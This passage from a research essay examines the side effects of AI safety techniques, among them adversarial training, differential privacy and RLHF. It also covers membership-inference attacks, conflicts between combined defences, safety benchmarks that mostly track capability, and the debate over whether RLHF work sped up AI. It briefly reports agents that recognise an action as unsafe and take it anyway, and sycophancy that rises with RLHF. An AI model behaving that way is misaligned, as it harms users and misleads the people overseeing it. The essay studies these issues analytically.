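Some results don't fit the account. DP-SGD did badly on handwritten 8s even though 500 training images carried much the same information. In the artificial task of Shi and colleagues, gradient noise helped a network start using a weak signal, the opposite of limiting what it relies on.

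### Where RLHF and newer alignment training fit

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore something, whereas RLHF rewards it for favouring something, so the side effects of RLHF depend on what people prefer. Sycophancy, for example, rises if the reward favours agreement and falls if it favours correction. Adversarial training and dropout have no comparable preference that could be reversed.

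RLHF includes one restriction, the penalty for moving away from the original model, but in theory this penalty helps to preserve variety. Saying that an RLHF model becomes less sensitive to the random draw that selects its answer only restates that its answers are alike.

Inoculation prompting fits the account better. It limits how much the weights learn from a trait the developer names. This helped when the trait was a misleading link between ambiance and high ratings, but inoculating against a pattern that also holds in new data should lower accuracy. Training on ethical reasoning, by contrast, works by adding information.

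### Is the useful version still the safe one?

The version of a technique with the largest side benefit often no longer provides the protection it was designed for. The noise-only methods that did best for rare groups give no privacy guarantee, and networks trained with AdvProp may not resist attacks. Adversarial training helped most with damaged images when the perturbation limit was an eighth of the usual size. On two of the transfer datasets, most of the gain appeared at a limit far too small for the training to protect against an attacker.

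Transfer to CIFAR is an exception, because accuracy kept rising up to an ℓ2 limit of about 3, which is large enough to give substantial resistance to adversarial attacks on the original task, but fine-tuning on ordinary images could weaken that resistance. VaultGemma also kept a meaningful privacy guarantee, but its general ability was well below that of similar models without one.

In several cases, an ordinary method would probably have achieved much of the benefit. Random noise could replace adversarial search when fine-tuning language models, ordinary reweighting beat private importance sampling on CelebA, and best-of-16 sampling beat RLHF on summaries. Virtual adversarial training is the clearest exception, because it outperformed random perturbations. The CIFAR transfer experiments did not include this comparison.

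### Robust models can reveal more about their training data

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that models that ignore small changes to their input depend more on individual training examples, which suggests that insensitivity is not a single general property. They tested membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be private information. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, membership reveals that someone was a patient there.

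The basic attack classifies a record as training data if the model gives the correct label with confidence above a threshold. A variant perturbs the record first and uses the model's confidence on the perturbed version. Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the better attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary network and 75.7% against an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network leaked about 3.5 times as much, measured by the attack's lead over guessing. The attack's accuracy also rose with the perturbation limit, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. The study's largest increase in leakage was 4.5-fold, on photographs of faces with a defence that mathematically verifies its predictions.

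Robust overfitting accounts for nearly all of the CIFAR-10 figure. The robust network correctly classified 96.1% of attacked training images but only 46.6% of attacked test images. An attacker who perturbs each image and guesses "training data" whenever the network still classifies it correctly would be right for 96.1% of the training images and 53.4% of the test images, or 74.7% on average.

Song and colleagues also measured dependence on individual examples directly. They removed ten training images at a time, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on the missing images changed. Across 60 images, confidence changed more in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one. They attribute this to adversarial training making a network hold its prediction steady under small changes to the pixels of each training image, which gives each image more influence over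 the decision boundary.

The conflict between robustness and privacy may not be fundamental. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, networks with verified defences leaked less than an ordinary network, although they also fitted their training data poorly. A regularizer that makes a network's outputs for clean and attacked images more alike gave more encouraging results. On the same dataset, it reduced the success of membership inference against an adversarially trained network from 64.5% to 51.5%, below the 57.1% for an ordinary network. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. Song and colleagues leave open whether future defences can avoid the conflict entirely. They cite evidence that dropout and weight penalties reduce membership inference, so ordinary regularizers can also improve privacy, though without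 a guarantee.

These figures may understate the privacy risk to some individuals. Song and Mittal (2020) warn in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* that average attack accuracy can hide records whose membership an attacker can infer with high confidence.

### Combining robustness with privacy

One possible remedy is to combine adversarial training with DP-SGD. Hayes, Balle and Kumar tried this in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022), training a small convolutional network on MNIST with a privacy loss of ε = 3.8.

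| Training | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.03% |
| Adversarial | 99.20% |
| Private | 96.10% |
| Adversarial and private | 94.43% |

Differential privacy alone lowered the score by 2.93 points, and adversarial training alone raised it by 0.17. If the two effects added up, the network trained with both would have scored 96.27%, but it scored nearly two points less.

Hayes and colleagues explain the difficulty with logistic regression on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. At the best solution, the largest curvature of the adversarial loss is

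c / (2‖θ‖),

where c is the attack limit and ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights. High curvature means that a small change in the weights can change the loss a lot, and in their experiments it tended to go with lower test accuracy. Adversarial training raises the curvature by increasing c. Clipping raises it too, because it keeps the weights small. With c = 0.1 and weights of length 1, the curvature is 0.05. Doubling c and halving the weights makes it 0.2, four times as high.

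One study compared 2,500 logistic regression models trained on MNIST with clipping but no noise to 2,500 trained with full differential privacy. The two sets showed almost the same patterns, so in this simple setting clipping alone is enough to produce the conflict, even though it gives no privacy guarantee. Noise may matter more in larger problems, because in the study's formulas for how fast the loss falls during training, noise adds a term that grows with the number of input dimensions. The study does not claim that these formulas are tight.

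Adversarial training also improved accuracy under attack by less when it was combined with differential privacy, and the reduction was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The formulas predict a larger reduction on CIFAR-10 because its images have more dimensions, but the two experiments also used different networks and privacy levels.

### Predicting the effects on other risks

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defences affect risks they were not meant to address. The table gives its findings for adversarial training and differential privacy, including each method's intended effects.

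| Risk | With adversarial training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Lower (intended) | Usually higher |
| Poisoned training data | Still effective | Mixed evidence |
| Membership inference | Higher | Lower (intended) |
| Reconstruction of training data | Higher | Lower |
| Inferring the make-up of the training data | Usually higher | Lower, unless the attacker adapts |
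| Unequal accuracy | Higher | Higher |

Some of the higher risks come from side effects that are useful elsewhere. For example, robust networks have interpretable loss gradients, which help attackers reconstruct training images. They also tend to learn stable features of the data, which can reveal information such as the share of training records that came from women.

Differential privacy can make adversarial examples easier to find because DP-SGD leaves training examples closer to the decision boundary. Private models may look robust against gradient-based attacks only because their gradients are uninformative, and then fail against other attacks. However, the survey cites a study in which some settings of DP-SGD produced robust models.

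Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie these interactions. They list ten factors that influence one or both, such as the size of the training set, the length of its tail and the capacity of the model. For each defence and each risk, they record which factors rise or fall with it. They predict that a defence will increase a risk if a factor moves in the same direction for both, and reduce it if the factor moves in opposite directions.

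They tested this on training that makes a model treat demographic groups alike. Attackers use differences between the model's outputs for different groups to reconstruct private inputs. The training makes those outputs harder to tell apart, so it should make reconstruction harder. With ten attributes per person in census data, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 attributes, it barely changed, which also fits their account that additional attributes already make reconstruction difficult.

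The method is less convincing for adversarial training and membership inference. Six of the ten factors apply to both, and four of those six point to a lower risk, but Song and colleagues measured a higher one. The method gives the right answer only if an expert decides that one of the other two factors matters most: how differently the model treats training examples and new ones. But that difference is almost exactly what a membership attack measures, so it does little to explain why the attack succeeds. Duddu and colleagues say their framework suggests correlation, not causation.

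A narrower task is to predict whether two defences will interfere with each other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a method called Def\Con, which needs no training runs. For two defences that engineers apply one after the other, it works as follows:

1. Check whether both act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training.
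2. If they do, predict a conflict if the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it may override the first. Otherwise predict no conflict.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the first relies on a weakness in the model. Some watermarks, for example, prove who owns a model by having it memorize images with a hidden trigger.
4. If it does, predict a conflict if the second defence reduces that weakness. Otherwise predict no conflict.

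Def\Con predicts that DP-SGD will interfere with watermarks that depend on memorizing unusual examples, because DP-SGD limits memorization. The same limit makes private models lose rare facts, but with a watermark the owner wants the model to memorize something useless for prediction.

Def\Con was right about seven of eight combinations that earlier studies had tested, and about 27 of 30 new ones on two image datasets. The second result is only five more than always predicting "no conflict" would have got right, because 22 of the 30 pairs worked well together. Def\Con found five of the eight real conflicts among the new pairs. Better tuning later removed one of the three it had missed.

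Another missed conflict involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to disable hidden triggers. Pruning reduced accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing images and from 37.4% to zero on photographs of faces. Accuracy on clean images rose from 86.9% to 90.4% for clothing and from 73.4% to 80.3% for faces, about the level of an undefended network. Pruning seems to have undone much of the adversarial training, removing both its protection and the loss of clean accuracy it had caused. None of the pruning thresholds or adversarial training strengths tested resolved the conflict.

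Def\Con would predict a conflict between adversarial training and DP-SGD, since both change the whole model during training. Its evaluation did not include such pairs, because combining them usually requires modifying at least one method. Other researchers have made such modifications, for example by putting both goals into one training objective, so a predicted conflict means only that the standard versions are unlikely to work together.

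Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) note in *AMULET* that such interactions have not yet been comprehensively evaluated, and offer a software library for doing so. They have used it to run DP-SGD on a language model with three billion parameters, but its defences do not yet include dropout or RLHF.

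## Should a safety technique be judged by its side effects?

A company that trains a model adversarially gets every effect of that training, so it has to weigh them all. There is more disagreement about whether side effects should also count when researchers judge the technique as a contribution to safety. Some count side benefits in its favour because they encourage adoption, while others count gains in general capability against it. A simpler approach is to ignore side effects and judge only whether the technique does what it was designed to do.

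### Side benefits and adoption

Companies under pressure to release the most capable model may avoid a safety technique that makes it less capable. This loss of capability is called the alignment tax, and reducing it should make safety techniques more common. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax for a very simple technique, a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but noticeably improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered accuracy at every model size. The paper warned that stronger alignment techniques might still reduce capability.

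*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported a negative alignment tax, meaning that a safer method also performed better. It compared reward models for maths trained with outcome supervision, which labels only whether the final answer is right, and process supervision, which labels each step. Lightman and colleagues consider process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome supervision can reward wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer.

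People labelled 800,000 steps for the study. The resulting reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 0.77, but if one drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.16. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, process supervision reached 72.9% and outcome supervision 63.8%. Choosing the most common answer, with no reward model, reached 61.3%.

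The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both methods. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. The gain in accuracy is therefore well supported, although step labels also carry more information than a single label for the answer.

The evidence for greater safety is much weaker. The study tested how well reward models select correct solutions but did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it can't show that such training would make a model more honest or easier to oversee. Companies are more likely to adopt a technique that improves performance, whether or not it makes models safer, so the argument from adoption needs separate evidence of safety.

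### Capability gains as a cost

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capability that comes from pursuing a safety goal. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but could also do more damage, so they regard the overall effect on safety as mixed. They recommend measuring a technique's effect on both safety and general capability, and checking whether safety improved more than it would have by default.

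Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point on a safety test. A technique that adds four points of capability and three of safety has improved safety by one point more than expected. A technique that adds two points of safety and no capability has improved it by two points more than expected, so it does better by this standard despite its smaller total safety gain.

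Human feedback is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's main examples. Users prefer smarter models, so training on preferences about summaries or code tends to make a model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer the objection that safety researchers need more capable models to study by arguing that other people are already building them and that many neglected safety problems don't require them. They agree with Askell and colleagues that researchers should reduce how much capability is lost when safety features are added, but they disagree about safety features that make a model more capable.

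Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. Safetywashing is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score.
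3. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, with higher meaning safer, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation between models. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly looks much like another capability test. The table gives some of the main results.

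| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
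| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. More capable models were better at recognizing moral norms, but they did not behave more ethically in the games and were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues also criticize research on overseeing AI for shifting towards step-by-step feedback that mainly improves maths performance. This shift is the weakness in the case for a negative alignment tax.

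Correlations across small sets of models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that one measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across twenty. For 26 unrelated models, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. The largest correlations in the table are well beyond that, but the 0.33 for Discrim-Eval could be due to chance.

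A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular technique did. In Ren and colleagues' study, accuracy on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Yet AdvProp raised one network's ImageNet-A score ten times as much as it raised its ordinary accuracy. Comparing the same model with and without a technique is a more direct test.

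Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work but doubt that researchers will keep to them. They report that Google DeepMind used part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Benchmark creators interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) were often unsure whether anyone was using their benchmarks as intended, or at all.

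A better-designed metric can remove some of the problem. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, is the sum of two terms:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

averaged over the levels of confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another that is always 99% confident but right 95% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of about 0.05 because lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. For a measure based on the first term alone, the figure was 0.20.

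A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If the benchmark measures something real, more capable models will probably do better on it anyway, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as capability increases. Somewhat encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability substantially more than general progress in capability would predict.

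Better safety scores don't necessarily mean less total risk, because the possible harm grows as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design weapons. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment has improved with capability by several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

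### Keeping to the guarantee

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee for individual training examples holds whether accuracy rises or falls. One could therefore judge DP-SGD by that guarantee alone and treat a smaller generalization gap as an ordinary engineering benefit, to be compared with the effects of weight decay or dropout. This view is supported by the fact that side benefits often turned out to be separable from the protection. For example, gradient noise without clipping gives better accuracy on rare groups than DP-SGD does, but it provides no privacy guarantee.

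A guarantee covers only the risk it was defined for, and adversarial training can make membership inference easier, which means an attacker can more easily tell whether a particular example was in the training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika object more generally to judging safety work by whether it directly prevents a particular failure. They see safety as a property of the whole system, and say it also depends on monitoring, competitive pressure and the cost of safety features.

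Most alignment training has no formal guarantee, so to judge RLHF as a safety technique, researchers have to decide which behaviour it was supposed to improve and measure that behaviour.

### Did RLHF research speed up AI?

RLHF's main side benefit, a more useful product, may also be the main way it harms safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the early work he helped lead. He argues that researchers needed to solve basic alignment problems before they could study harder ones. He thinks the work had little effect on capabilities, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of unused capability that could later produce faster and more abrupt progress.

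In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access and better underlying models. Habryka then estimated total annual AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano agreed that the figure was plausible. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building AGI.

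These guesses concern ChatGPT, and RLHF's share of the effect is even less certain. OpenAI had earlier trained text-davinci-002 on selected examples and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, which allows a rough comparison. Christiano saw real but modest differences between the two, though commenters noted that the models might also differ in other ways. Habryka later pointed to the erratic first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had not been trained with RLHF, but others blamed its behavior on poor training data. A proper test would have required training the same base model both ways and offering both versions to the public through the same interface.

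Another commenter argued that safety researchers had either achieved nothing by developing RLHF, because others would have done it anyway, or had sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This answers the dilemma, but timing affects the harms as well as the benefits. Early RLHF gave researchers more time to study its failures, and it also gave companies a better product sooner.

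In August 2026, Richard Ngo reopened the argument in *What just happened?* Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that researchers at three leading companies advanced capabilities in the name of alignment. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT could search the web, and its developers defended this as a way to make models more honest. ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code. Ngo's example from Anthropic is the study by Askell and colleagues, who in his view were creating a general assistant so that they would have something to align. The same study can therefore support both the claim that the alignment tax is low and the case against doing capability research under a safety label.

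Ngo's evidence that RLHF mattered more than imitation is weaker. He cites a finding that people preferred the small InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which he says had supervised fine-tuning. The published comparison used GPT-3 without that fine-tuning, so the result combines the effects of imitation and RLHF.

His criticism of the overhang argument is more persuasive. Using up easy improvements now slows later progress only if something else, such as chip supply, then limits it. Ngo observes that people concerned about safety have found reasons to speed up almost every input to AI, so little is left to limit progress later. If AI systems can soon accelerate their own software research, as some of these people now expect, earlier progress brings that point closer.

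Ngo's main concern is that arguments about what would have happened otherwise are flexible enough to justify whatever a researcher already wants to do. He asks researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit when those beliefs prove wrong. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. The leader of Anthropic's AI oversight research team replied that restricting the questions researchers may ask conflicts with scientific progress. A member of a research group in Prague said that it had withheld ideas for improving AI agents in 2023, received almost no credit for this, and had trouble finding funding.

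The dispute now extends to AI systems that do alignment research. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a post from the same month, lists building such systems as a likely repeat of earlier mistakes. The models that Anthropic's automated researchers trained do well on the balance that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. But agents that are good at alignment research could probably also help with capability research, and no test of the trained models would detect that.

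RLHF probably brought some investment forward by making assistants more useful. The size of that effect depends on how popular an assistant trained only by imitation would have been, and nobody ran that comparison. Claims about a technique's effect on the pace of AI therefore need an argument separate from any measurement of what the technique does to a model.

### Representations or behaviour

Many side effects of adversarial training are changes in representations, such as smaller circuits or features that people can recognize. These changes matter only if they predict something that users or overseers care about. Better features help an engineer if they raise accuracy on a new task, and a smaller circuit helps an auditor if it makes errors easier to find.

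Knowledge inside a model may not affect what it does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognized an action as unsafe but took it anyway. A technique that clarified the model's representation of danger might not have prevented this, but it could still help if a monitor used that representation to stop the action.

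Behavioural tests have gaps too, and can miss traits like those that certain prompts brought back in inoculated models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites evidence that safety training doesn't carry over well between types of task, and that most language models do worse at classifying content than at writing it. Evidence from inside a model is most useful when it predicts a failure that behavioural tests have missed, as when Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that a model would miscount brackets in long lists.

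How well people can work with the model also matters. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives benchmarks two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether they test a user's ability to redirect the model's work and one for whether they test a user's ability to check its output. A benchmark that grades only final answers gets 0 on both. Claims that a technique makes models easier to understand could be tested in a similar way, by giving auditors the same amount of time to look for planted errors in an ordinary model and in a robust one.

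### A combined evaluation

Studies of side effects usually report one or two of them, often on different networks. For a fuller evaluation, researchers would train three models on the same data: an ordinary one, one with a well-tuned ordinary regularizer, and one with the safety technique. They would give all three the same training compute and number of tuning trials, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report four kinds of result for each model.

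| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protected risk | Accuracy under strong attacks, ε for privacy, or the rate of unwanted behaviour |
| Other risks | Membership inference against a robust model, adversarial attacks on a private one, or sycophancy after RLHF |
| Rare groups | Accuracy for each group and for rare facts, with margins of error |
| Transfer | Accuracy on new tasks with frozen features and after fine-tuning, and the variety of good answers for models that write text |

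Progress on the risk a safety technique is meant to reduce can be measured as in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, by the share of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that a method closes. Suppose the ordinary model misbehaves in 20% of tests, the regularized model in 17%, and the model with the safety technique in 5%. The regularizer has closed 15% of the gap and the safety technique 75%, so regularization alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The same comparison applies to transfer.

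Researchers should name the groups, tasks and other risks they will test before training. If they test for 20 side effects that are all absent, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Small groups also need enough test examples. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a group with 180 examples and about two for a group with 1,000.

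The results should stay separate, because a combined score would let better transfer hide a loss of privacy. A claim that the technique improves safety should rest on how much it reduces the risk it is meant to reduce, and any increase in other risks should count against it. Transfer and accuracy matter to someone deciding whether to use the technique, but they are not evidence of safety.

This evaluation may be too expensive for a large language model because it requires three full training runs. Researchers could run it on smaller models first and check the most important results at full size. It is already affordable for image classifiers. Comparing networks adversarially trained at several perturbation limits would show whether the network that transfers best also leaks the most about its training images.
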